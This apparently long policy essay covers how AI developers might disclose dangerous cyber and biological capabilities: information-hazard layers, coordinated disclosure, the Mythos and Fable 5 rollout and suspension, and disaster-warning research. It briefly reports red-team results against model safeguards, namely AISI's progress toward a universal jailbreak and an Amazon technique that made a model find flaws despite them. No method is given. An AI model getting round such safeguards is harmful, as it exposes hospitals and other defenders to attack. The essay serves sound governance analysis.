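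The law also treats cyber and biological findings differently. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, notes that cyberattacks are common and that companies and governments have established ways to share information about them, at least when it is unclassified. There is no equivalent for biological findings. A company that passes on controlled information can be fined or prosecuted under laws against the spread of weapons, so its safest course may be to tell nobody. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks Congress may have to change some of these rules.

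According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who measure how much AI helps people with weapons work may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They often test harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to judge how well the results apply to weapons work. The evidence a developer withholds may therefore be quite uncertain.

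### How much detail to release

A developer can reduce the danger by publishing some layers of a finding and restricting others.

| Layer | In the hospital case | What a verifier gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can break into hospital software | A claim to investigate | A hint about where to look |
| Level | It succeeded in 6 of 10 trials | A comparison with thresholds, other models and human experts | An idea of which model is worth stealing or misusing |
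| Test method | The tools, prompts, time limit and scoring | The means to repeat the test and find faults in it | Possibly a way to draw out the same ability |
| Transcripts | Everything the model did in all ten trials | Evidence of why it succeeded or failed | Working attacks |

Publishing a model's level of ability usually helps verifiers much more than attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a model that answered 43.8% of laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for human experts. A reader can learn from these scores that the model may be a useful adviser, but not how to make a weapon. The review warns that such scores can be misleading because a model does better on questions that resemble its training data. Verifiers need information about the test itself to check for this.

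*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much AI helps beginners with computer-based biology, reports combined results but leaves out anything that could serve as instructions. The researchers argue that withholding the results would slow the development of training, access controls and other protections.

The test method is harder to classify because it contains several kinds of information. The number of trials and the scoring rules are rarely dangerous to publish, but a technique that makes a model reveal more of what it knows would work for attackers too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats some research on testing as something rivals can share, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be sensitive. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, sets a fairly specific criterion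 for information hazards in biology and chemistry, which the number of trials would not meet. Its examples are detailed information about acquiring a weapon, about completing a critical step in an attack, or about a particular pathogen when the facts are not widely known.

Transcripts are the most useful layer for someone who doubts the result. In the hospital case, a reviewer might find that the model failed four times because a testing tool had crashed, so "6 of 10" would understate its ability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside testers with more information and access would miss fewer dangerous abilities and raise fewer false alarms. It accepts that these testers could leak secrets or learn how to defeat a safeguard. It proposes remedies used in other industries, including temporary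 accounts, records of which files a person opened, and supervised rooms for reading documents.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes choosing one of four levels of disclosure for each item: publishing it in full, publishing it with redactions, showing it to vetted outsiders, or announcing that it exists and releasing it later. Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing processes secret but publish trial plans and data on side effects. The comparison works for test scores and statistical methods, but less well for techniques that draw out a dangerous ability. Publishing such a technique could help others draw out the ability, whereas a trial plan doesn't help anyone make the drug.

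Cryptography might eventually let outsiders check some results without seeing the sensitive material. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that a developer could use one to prove that a particular model got the stated score on a specified test, while keeping its weights and training data private. The proof would not show that the test was good. Charnock and colleagues add that these tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large computations.

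### What secrecy costs

A mistake in an unpublished test may go unnoticed because only the people who designed the test can look for it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared three developers' reports with the STREAM reporting standard, argues that more detailed reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest better methods. But publishing a finding does not guarantee that outsiders will check it. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. With so small a sample, the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the coding alone.

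Secrecy also leaves defenders preparing for the wrong danger, or for none. A DNA synthesis company that does not know how much current models help beginners cannot tell whether its screening is still strict enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the evidence gap adds to already substantial uncertainty about the size of the biological and chemical risks. Officials who see only the public evidence could therefore spend too much on these risks as easily as too little.

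Bostrom's list of information hazards also includes "embarrassment hazard", the risk that facts about a person or organisation will damage their reputation. A developer could therefore truthfully call an unflattering test result an information hazard even if no attacker could use it. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders ask for secrecy.

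Fear of embarrassment can be a reason to keep some discussions private. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets US interest rates, which found that publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings discouraged members from dissenting and seemed to make the debate worse. Staff arguing over whether a model is safe might likewise speak less freely if the public could read every word. This would justify withholding a record of who said what, but not the evidence discussed.

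### How to keep the exception narrow

Navaie worries that an exception for information hazards will become a cover for "selective opacity", and proposes a procedure to prevent this. A committee that includes an independent reviewer would have to record five things before it approved a restriction:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how serious the harm is
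- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- which step of the ladder applies
- when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider

Under Navaie's procedure, the committee members who decide to withhold material would sign a public log listing the kinds of material withheld and the date when the decision expires and is reconsidered. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a second committee with at least half its members new would review it. Anthropic already discloses each redaction in its risk reports and tries to give a reason. The procedure would add named decision-makers, an expiry date and an appeal.

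One objection to a public log is that it can attract attackers, who may assume that a secret is valuable because someone is working to keep it. Vague entries reduce this danger but make the decision to withhold harder to challenge. In the hospital case, the entry "attack transcripts withheld until the maker has repaired the flaws" would probably be safe. For a biological finding, even naming the category of material might give attackers a clue. Navaie designed the procedure for research papers. To use it for a product launch, a company would have to find reviewers who could act quickly enough and were willing to put their names to the decision.

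Wasil and colleagues propose that companies start with an internal review board that includes at least one person each from the technical safety, governance and security teams. Based on how often companies published in 2023, they expected each board to review only three to ten major decisions in full. Researchers would also fill in a questionnaire about possible misuse before a major release. Wasil and colleagues warn that board members may fear retaliation if they oppose a release that managers want, and that researchers may treat the questionnaire as a formality or use it to justify a decision they have already made. A board of employees might also be too willing to agree that an embarrassing finding was dangerous.

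Under the third proposal, a company would place a time-stamped paper in an encrypted archive, with a statement of why it was withholding it. It would publish both when another team released a similar result, and could choose to publish after a set period even if nobody did. The scientist Robert Hooke did something similar when he published his law of springs as an anagram, so that he could later prove he had found it first. For a risk finding, the time stamp would also show how long the company had known. But waiting for another team makes sense mainly for discoveries that help competitors. If a developer withheld a warning until someone else published it, its earlier knowledge would not help the people in danger.

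Hersman proposes moving the hardest cases to a classified centre that government and companies would run together. Companies could report what their models can do and ask whether a finding was too dangerous to release, and officials could compare it with intelligence about real attackers. To encourage honest reports, the government would limit companies' legal liability and could not use the information to punish them. The centre would help with biological findings, where a developer may not know which details matter to an attacker. But few people could check the centre's judgment. Hersman expects security clearances to be slow and to go only to US citizens, and says that most countries already know far less about these threats than the United States and Britain do.

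Some people would rather allow no exceptions to publishing findings. Bostrom suggests that the strongest argument for this position is itself about an information hazard, namely that norms of honest reporting are fragile and may break down once people start excusing convenient exceptions. The argument has some force for test scores and conclusions about risk, which companies have many reasons to hide and attackers can seldom use. It is much weaker for working instructions for causing harm, because a company can honestly report that its model produced such instructions without publishing them.

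## Who should hear of a dangerous capability first, and how long before the public?

People who find dangerous flaws in software follow a routine that security researchers call coordinated disclosure. They first tell the company that can repair the software, give it time to do so, and then tell everyone. In 2024, a group of AI policy researchers proposed adapting this routine to dangerous capabilities in AI models. It works well for some AI findings, such as a trick that gets past one model's safeguards, but less well for a dangerous capability itself, because no single company can repair that.

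### How software flaws reach the public

Someone who finds a software flaw, who may be a researcher, a customer or a rival company, reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor reproduces the flaw, writes a fix and sends it to customers. The finder and the vendor then publish a description of the flaw, so that customers who have not installed the fix learn why they should, and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

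A coordinator can take over when a vendor does not answer or when the same flaw affects products from dozens of vendors. The best-known coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, contacts the affected vendors and tries to get them to publish together.

Many people who find software flaws set a deadline for publishing them, because a vendor without one may leave its customers exposed for years. CERT normally publishes 45 days after the initial report, even if there is no fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Publishing before there is a fix helps attackers, but the threat of it gives vendors a strong reason to finish on time.

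### A clearinghouse for capabilities

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapted this routine to AI in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, after interviewing 66 experts from governments, companies, think tanks and universities. They use "dual-use capability" to mean high performance at a task that poses a serious risk to security or public safety, such as finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Some of these abilities also help defenders.

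The finders in this scheme include developers' own testers, outside evaluators such as METR, independent researchers and government institutes. They report to a coordinator, preferably a US government office, which identifies the type of danger, judges how urgent it is, and passes the report to the defenders who can act. For a cyber capability, the defenders would include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); for a biological one, the health department and companies that make DNA to order. If a model might escape human control, the main defender could be its developer.

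A report would identify the model, list the tests and their results, describe the safeguards, and give the amount of computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which a competitor or thief could use and defenders do not need. O'Brien and colleagues also want legal protection for companies and employees who report, since a company that admits to a dangerous capability risks leaks, bad publicity and trouble with regulators.

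To sort reports of dangerous capabilities, O'Brien and colleagues recommend something like CISA's scheme for software flaws, which classifies each flaw by what the recipient should do about it, from tracking it to acting at once. People would first have to agree on what the categories mean. O'Brien and colleagues warn that one reader might take a "high" danger to mean about 10 expected deaths, and another 1,000 or more.

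In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter version of the proposal, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) estimate that the coordinating office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year. They expect it to handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually, most from the 5 to 10 companies with the most advanced models. They proposed placing it in the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which was already receiving some test results under a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

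One scenario from O'Brien and colleagues resembles the invented hospital finding. Partway through training, a developer discovers that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA repeats the test and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws in several industries so that vendors can repair them. A year later, a hostile country builds a model with the same ability, but its attacks achieve little.

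The United States is now setting up a narrower clearinghouse. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the June order on government testing, calls for the Treasury secretary to form it in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Aaj TV's *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security* (2026), it will coordinate software scanning and keep participants from interfering with each other. On that description, it would handle flaws that models find, but reports that a model had become dangerous would have to go elsewhere.

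Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that the order deals with the models themselves in a separate voluntary framework. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The order therefore puts the public last, after the government and trusted partners.

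### Why a capability is harder to disclose than a flaw

The hospital finding involves disclosing both the flaws in the software and the model's ability to find such flaws. The software's vendor can repair the flaws, but no single party can contain the ability. The model's developer can restrict its own model but not a rival's, and nobody can recall an open model, because anyone can download its weights.

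This removes the natural end of the waiting period. Someone who finds a software flaw can publish it once customers have the fix. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to face deadlines for reporting a capability to the coordinator, but their aim of giving defenders "maximal time" before it becomes public does not set a publication date. A publication deadline also puts pressure on a software vendor because the vendor knows about the flaw and can fix it, whereas thousands of hospitals that have not been told about a capability cannot respond to a deadline.

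Secrecy is also harder to keep when so many people need to act. O'Brien and colleagues say that defenders can stay ahead only if attackers either don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Anthropic lost the secrecy of Mythos's capabilities early. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a draft blog post leaked through human error and a badly configured publishing system. In the draft, Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. A disclosure plan that depends on keeping a capability's existence secret can therefore fail through one mistake.

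Defenders who receive a powerful model first may gain little if they have too few programmers to deal with the flaws it finds. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so organisations to use Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, or roughly 200 each. Anthropic considers checking, disclosing and repairing flaws to be the bottleneck now that models can find so many. A vendor that received 200 reports at once and could repair ten a week would need 20 weeks, well beyond a 90-day deadline.

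### How much time defenders get

How useful an early warning is depends on how soon others can do the same thing. Counting in months from the finding, a simple calculation gives the defenders' margin:

margin = time until others match the model − delay before defenders hear − time defenders need

Suppose the developer in the hospital case releases its model, with good safeguards, two months after the finding. The software's maker needs two months to fix the flaws, and hospitals need four more to install the fix, so the defenders need six months.

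The time until others match the model is more uncertain. Open models matter most, because a user can strip out their safeguards. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That December, AISI estimated the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are for general ability, so the lag for attacks on hospital software could be shorter or longer. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

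| Months from release until others match the model | Margin if the maker hears on the day of the finding | Margin if the maker hears at release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 month | −3 months |
| 6 | +2 months | 0 |
| 12 | +8 months | +6 months |

With a three-month lag, attackers have a month to use the flaws even if the developer tells the maker immediately. Telling the maker two months sooner would give defenders two more months in every row, but so would helping hospitals install the repair in two months instead of four. With a twelve-month lag, defenders finish in time either way.

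The order of recipients also matters. If the maker of the flawed product had to wait while the government spent 30 days with the model, it would lose a month. It would have lost three under the 90 days in the May draft. The developer could avoid most of this delay by telling the maker about the flaws at once and sending it the model later.

The calculation also shows when to tell the hospitals. With a six-month lag, others will match the model eight months after the finding. Hospitals need four months to install the repair, so they must have it by the end of month four. If the developer kept everything secret until month six to give the maker more time, the hospitals would still be installing the repair for two months after others had matched the model. With a three-month lag, they would need the repair by the end of month one, before it existed. The developer would then do better to warn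 them early, so that they could disconnect vulnerable equipment or watch it more closely.

These margins assume that nobody steals the model or gets round its safeguards first. Rivals may also catch up sooner than a developer expects. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it confirmed the capability less than a month later. The companies use different tests and one rival is not "many", but defenders who had planned on a lead of 6 to 12 months would have had reason to work faster.

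### From Mythos Preview to the suspension of Fable 5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders, a group of technology and security firms. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared Mythos would make large cyberattacks more likely that year.

Anthropic's page for this programme, *Project Glasswing*, names 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic also told the public what the model could do and published a technical account of how the model finds and repairs flaws.

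On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Healthcare, power and water had not been well represented in the first group, so a hospital supplier was more likely to join in the second group, eight weeks after the first. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting. In the same announcement, the company wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

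A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, now describing its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". When the safeguards detected a request about hacking, a less capable model would answer instead. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had moved, given that it had recently considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

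AISI briefly tested the safeguards before the launch and made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Participants in a public contest had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one. Anthropic disclosed both results in its launch post and said it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower technique that made Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its foreign employees. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026),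 Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws that the technique had exposed. In one case the technique had also produced code that exploited a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. This is the company's own assessment of a finding that had taken its newest models off the market. Anthropic adds that researchers from CAISI, the federal testing centre, tested its safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

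Anthropic built a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Officials lifted the export controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

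Coordinated disclosure works well for findings like Amazon's technique, which exploited a weakness in one company's product that the company could repair for every user at once. Normally, Anthropic would have received a report it could reproduce and a deadline for fixing the problem. Instead it received an order and had to work out which report had prompted it. The government could have included the technical details without acting any more slowly. It did have an argument for speed, since a technique that unlocked the full Mythos capability could have led to great damage within 90 days, or even seven.

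Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The current proposal would score a technique on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A government that accepted such a scale could decide in advance which scores justify suspending a model and which call for a private report to the developer.

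The company also promised to give designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse.

### Astra and the public warning

OpenAI told everyone about Astra at the same time, first in a warning on 7 August and then in a confirmation on 1 September, two days before the release. Federal officials also reviewed the model, but neither they nor OpenAI was required to disclose when the officials received it.

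| What outsiders received | Who received it | Days before general release |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview itself | About 50 organisations | 63 |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview | The public | 63 |
| Invitation to use Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations | 7 |
| Warning that Astra might have Critical capability | The public | 27 |
| Confirmation that it did | The public | 2 |

A hospital that read OpenAI's August warning could install overdue updates and check its backups, but it couldn't learn from the warning which of its systems Astra could break into. A Glasswing partner could search its own code with the model and repair what it found. That is far more useful, but only to the few invited organisations and the customers who use their software.

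If a developer thinks a capability is serious enough to give defenders a head start, it can usually tell everyone else that the capability exists without losing the defenders' advantage. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to the public on the day it gave its partners access, so a hospital outside the programme heard about the danger as soon as the partners did, though it still lacked the tool and the details of any flaws.

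### Who was left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Its roughly 200 partners were at most 0.1% of that number. Small software companies, local hospitals and most governments had to rely on others to find and fix the flaws that affected them.

A developer has good reasons to start with a short list. Each additional recipient is another place where a thief might steal access, and a company can choose 50 partners much faster than it can run an open competition. Repairs to widely used software also protect people outside the programme. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a hospital that uses it benefits without having to search for flaws itself. Anthropic estimated that for most of its new partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million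 people.

But this protection covers only the software that partners make. Anthropic may not know about a small company that supplies scheduling software to 30 clinics, and the large partners have no reason to examine that company's code. Attackers who find the large targets well defended could turn to companies like this.

A private list can also give the chosen companies a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell security products, and early access to the strongest model for finding flaws could help them win customers from smaller competitors. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. Anthropic said it generally favoured organisations whose failure would harm many others, but outsiders could not check how it had compared the candidates. A developer that chooses privately may unintentionally favour its own customers and suppliers.

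Anthropic has since made access more systematic. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, security teams could apply through a verification programme for access to the advanced cyber abilities of several models, including Mythos 5.2. Any organisation that applies is considered, including small suppliers unknown to Anthropic that might have been overlooked in April. Developers could go further by publishing their criteria, explaining refusals and letting an outside body hear appeals.

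Letting a government decide who hears first would remove the developer's commercial conflict of interest but introduce a national one. The export-control order excluded people by nationality, regardless of what they were defending. When access to Mythos 5 resumed, US organisations that the government had approved got it first. Some of the organisations invited on 2 June were outside the US and had at most ten days of access before the suspension. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for its international partners.

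The government has reason to be cautious, because a model that finds flaws for a foreign hospital can also find them for a foreign intelligence service. The case for withholding repairs and warnings is much weaker. A Spanish hospital that runs the same software as one in Ohio has the same flaws, and criminals who break into one may learn how to break into the other. Governments could therefore restrict the model to a short list of users while letting information about flaws reach every affected vendor, in any country.

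O'Brien and colleagues wanted their coordinator to be independent of any one party, but they wrote mainly for the United States and left open how it should share reports abroad. They mention the Five Eyes intelligence partners and the Australia Group, through which countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Sharing only with either group would leave out most countries. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, so an American coordinator would probably hear about their models before other governments did, and those governments would depend on its willingness to pass the reports on.

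### Notice before or during training

Defenders could have more time if developers told them about a capability before the model was finished. In O'Brien and colleagues' infrastructure example, the developer reports partway through training. They also suggest considering how a mandatory reporting system could include the projected capabilities of models that companies plan to train.

The maker of hospital software can't learn from a forecast which flaws to repair, so a forecast doesn't start the six months of work, but it can make that work faster. Suppose a warning before training gives hospitals time to simplify how they install updates, and installation then takes two months instead of four. With a three-month lag and immediate notice of the flaws, the defenders would finish a month early instead of a month late.

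Existing notices from this stage are too vague to help much. From the EU's compulsory notice about computing power, officials learn that a large model is coming but not what it will be able to do. OpenAI publicly warned of a danger in December 2025, eight months before its statement about Astra, but the warning concerned a whole generation of models. A more useful forecast would specify an ability, a probability, a date, and which defenders should prepare.

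Such forecasts will often be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues note that new abilities can emerge unexpectedly and go undetected for some time, so a developer may warn about the wrong one. Defenders will pay less attention if several warnings come to nothing. A forecast also reveals a company's plans. If competitors saw it, they might train a similar model sooner, which would shorten the lead time the forecast was supposed to extend. This is a reason to send detailed forecasts to a coordinator that can keep them confidential, and to give the public a more general version.

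Reports during training would be based on actual tests. They could also show gradual change, which worried several of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed. If developers report only sudden jumps, a model's success rate at attacking hospital software could rise from 10% to 60% over several versions without any one step seeming large enough to report. Regular results from fixed points in training would show the trend. They would also reach the developer's own security team early enough that it could improve protection before there are finished weights to steal.

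## Should a warning start from the finding or from what the recipient must do?

A hospital could hear about a dangerous capability months ahead and still waste the time. Staff who know only that a model can break into their software don't know what to switch off, when to do it, or whether their version has the flaw. A developer can start its warning from what it found, or it can start from what the hospital will have to decide and work backwards to the information needed for that decision.

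In the push model, the holder of the information decides what matters and sends it out. The holder's job ends once the message is sent, so it judges itself by how quickly the message went out and how many people it reached. In the response model, the sender first works out who could reduce the harm and what each of them would have to do. It then sends them what they need in time to act, gives them a way to ask questions, and checks afterwards whether they acted. If a hospital understands the warning and decides for good reasons to carry on as before, the warning has still worked.

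System cards clearly follow the push model, because a developer writes one document for all readers and does not follow up on how they use it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was closer to the response model, because the company chose partners that could repair important software and later counted the flaws they had found, though that count does not measure how many were repaired.

The response model also differs from answering requests because the developer makes first contact. A hospital can't ask about a capability it has never heard of, and a developer that waited for questions would mostly hear from organisations that already had contacts there.

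Researchers who study disaster warnings draw several similar distinctions, though neither label is a standard term. *Global early warning systems for natural hazards* (Basher, 2005) contrasts linear systems, in which experts deliver warnings in one direction, with "people-centred" ones, which the people at risk help to design and correct. Anticipation Hub's *Warnings as Social Processes* criticises engineers who treat the public as "the last mile" of a finished system, and says they should begin with "the first mile", meaning the needs of the people who will use the warning.

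*Connecting Warning with Decision and Action* (Scolobig, Potter and colleagues, 2022) explains that weather forecasters also distinguish between kinds of message. A hazard-based warning gives the expected wind speed. An impact-based warning adds that the wind may close the airport, and an action-based warning tells people what to do. These terms describe the content of a message, whereas push and response describe the whole process of warning. An impact-based warning is still a push if the forecaster sends it to everyone and never finds out whether anybody acted on it.

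### What disaster research found

People who run warning systems long judged them by speed and reach. According to *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026), decades of field research gradually persuaded scholars to judge them instead by whether people protected themselves in time.

Basher, who worked for the United Nations' early-warning platform, divides a complete early-warning system into four elements: knowledge of the risks, monitoring and forecasting, communication, and the capacity to respond. Monitoring is the best recognised, but he finds that systems typically fail in communication and preparedness. Forecasters gave accurate and frequent warnings of Hurricane Katrina's wind, rain and storm surge many hours before it struck New Orleans in 2005, but the public and officials responded inadequately. Many people also did not realise how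 weak the city's levees were.

An AI developer's tests correspond to the monitoring element. The developer may know precisely how often its model breaks into the hospital software, but not which hospitals run that software or whether they have anyone on duty at night who could disconnect it.

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), a review of more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, describes six steps that people usually go through to protect themselves. They hear the warning, understand it, believe it, accept that it applies to them, decide what to do, and do it. Some people drop out at every step. If a developer warned 100 hospitals and nine in ten got through each step, only about 53 would act. A developer that measured only how many hospitals heard the warning would count 90 and overestimate how well it had worked.

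Mileti and Sorensen consider a warning inadequate if it describes a risk without telling people what to do to stay safe. They suggest specific wording such as "ground higher than the top of City Hall" instead of "get to high ground", because people may not know how high the water will rise. They also found that most people will not follow an instruction unless the warning gives a reason that makes sense to them. A developer that told hospitals to disconnect their software without saying why could expect many to ignore it.

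The review traces many poor warnings to what it calls the detector viewpoint, which it summarises as detecting a danger well and then telling people about it. Scientists with this outlook sent officials technical projections they could not use. Officials watching a volcano, for example, might need to know where the lava would flow and how soon, but receive an account of the tremors. Mileti and Sorensen also call monitoring people's responses one of the most neglected parts of a warning system. Without it, the sender cannot correct a message that people have misunderstood.

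The review appeared when few people had a mobile phone, and most of the research concerns communities facing floods, storms and similar hazards. A hospital has managers, lawyers and IT staff, who may respond to a warning differently from a family at home. The general finding that recipients need more than a description of the hazard probably still applies, but the details may not.

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) explains why missing information causes delay. It draws on research into how people respond to hazards and disasters, and breaks the decision to act into five stages, each with a question the person needs to answer. The right-hand column below applies these questions to a hospital that has learned only that an AI model broke into its software in 6 of 10 trials.

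| Stage | Question | Can the hospital answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the risk | Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to? | Partly, if it trusts the developer |
| Assessing the risk | Do I need to take protective action? | Only if it knows whether attackers can get such a model |
| Searching for protection | What can be done to achieve protection? | Only from its own expertise |
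| Comparing the options | What is the best method of protection? | No |
| Acting | Does protective action need to be taken now? | No |

People who cannot answer one of these questions usually look for more information before they go on. Lindell and Perry warn that the search can continue until it is too late to act. They give the example of notices about contaminated water, which often tell people to boil their drinking water but don't explain whether they also need boiled water for making ice, brushing their teeth or washing vegetables.

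Not everyone goes through all five stages. People may immediately obey a very credible or powerful source without an explanation. Lindell and Perry also accept that it is not entirely clear what motivates people to protect themselves, and some studies found no link between how much risk people perceived and how well they prepared. Their model is therefore more useful for finding gaps in a warning than for predicting how many recipients will act.

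### The Ahr valley flood

Before the July 2021 flood in Germany's Ahr valley, the weather services issued a timely and correct forecast and warning, but nobody anticipated what the rain would do, and the authorities did not take adequate precautions (Reichstein, Benson and colleagues, *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence*, 2025).

A similar storm had hit north-eastern Germany a few weeks earlier with almost no effect. The land there is flatter and the soil sandier, so the rain soaked away faster. Someone who knew only how much rain was coming could not have told whether a storm would be harmless or disastrous. Similarly, a model that breaks into hospital software may be a nuisance to a hospital that keeps the software on an isolated network and a disaster for one that connects it to all its other systems.

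Poor communication was only part of the problem in this case. Some of the computer models that turn rainfall into a flood forecast also failed, because they left out debris in the water and changes to the shape of the river. Better communication could not have fixed this, because nobody had forecast the flooding.

One remedy is an impact-based warning, which adds the likely consequences to the forecast. Early studies suggest that these warnings make little difference, and Reichstein and colleagues think this is because the warnings still don't tell people what to do. Scolobig and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Impact-based warnings seem to improve people's understanding and raise their sense of risk, but this doesn't always change what they do. An AI developer that replaced "6 of 10 trials" with "attackers could shut down operating theatres" might therefore make the risk clearer,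 but it would still need to tell recipients what to do.

### How likely must the harm be before someone should act?

Recipients also need to know how certain the danger is, and how certain it has to be depends on what they would do about it. Forecasters use a simple calculation called the cost-loss rule. Let *C* be the cost of protecting oneself, *L* the loss that the protection would prevent if the harm came, and *p* the probability that it will come. Someone who does nothing can expect to lose *p* × *L* on average. Someone who takes precautions pays *C* whatever happens. Taking precautions is worthwhile when *C* is smaller than *p* × *L*, or, dividing both sides by *L*, when:

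*p* > *C* / *L*

A small clinic and a large hospital, both invented for this example, receive the warning about hospital software. The clinic uses the software for appointments and could disconnect it for a month at a cost of $10,000, mostly in staff time on the telephone. This would prevent a $500,000 loss if criminals attacked. The hospital uses it to schedule surgery, which it would have to postpone if it disconnected the software for a month. That would cost $3 million and prevent a $10 million loss if criminals attacked.

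| | Clinic | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of disconnecting | $10,000 | $3 million |
| Loss prevented if an attack comes | $500,000 | $10 million |
| Disconnect if the probability exceeds | 2% | 30% |
| Average gain from disconnecting at 10% | $40,000 | −$2 million |
| Average gain from disconnecting at 40% | $190,000 | $1 million |

If the chance of an attack in the coming month is 10%, the clinic should disconnect and the hospital should not, even though the hospital has far more to lose. A developer that waited until the chance reached 30% before advising anyone to disconnect would leave the clinic unprotected for too long. If it advised everyone to disconnect at 2%, the hospital would postpone operations over a risk too small to justify the delay.

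A warning could still be useful to the hospital before the probability reaches 30%. Suppose it could test its backups for $20,000, and working backups would reduce the damage from an attack by $1 million. The test would be worth doing if the probability of an attack were above 2%. Scolobig and colleagues recommend such cheap "no regrets" measures while confidence is low, partly because they prepare people for more disruptive steps later. The hospital and the clinic could therefore get their first warning on the same day, with different advice, and the hospital could get a second warning if the danger grew.

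The probability is the hardest part to supply. In the developer's test, the model succeeded in about 60% of attempts, but an attack also requires criminals to have such a model and choose this target. If criminals have a 50% chance of getting a comparable model this month, and a 20% chance of then attacking this software, the probability of a successful attack is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 6%. The developer knows most about the 60%, while an intelligence agency may know more about the other two figures.

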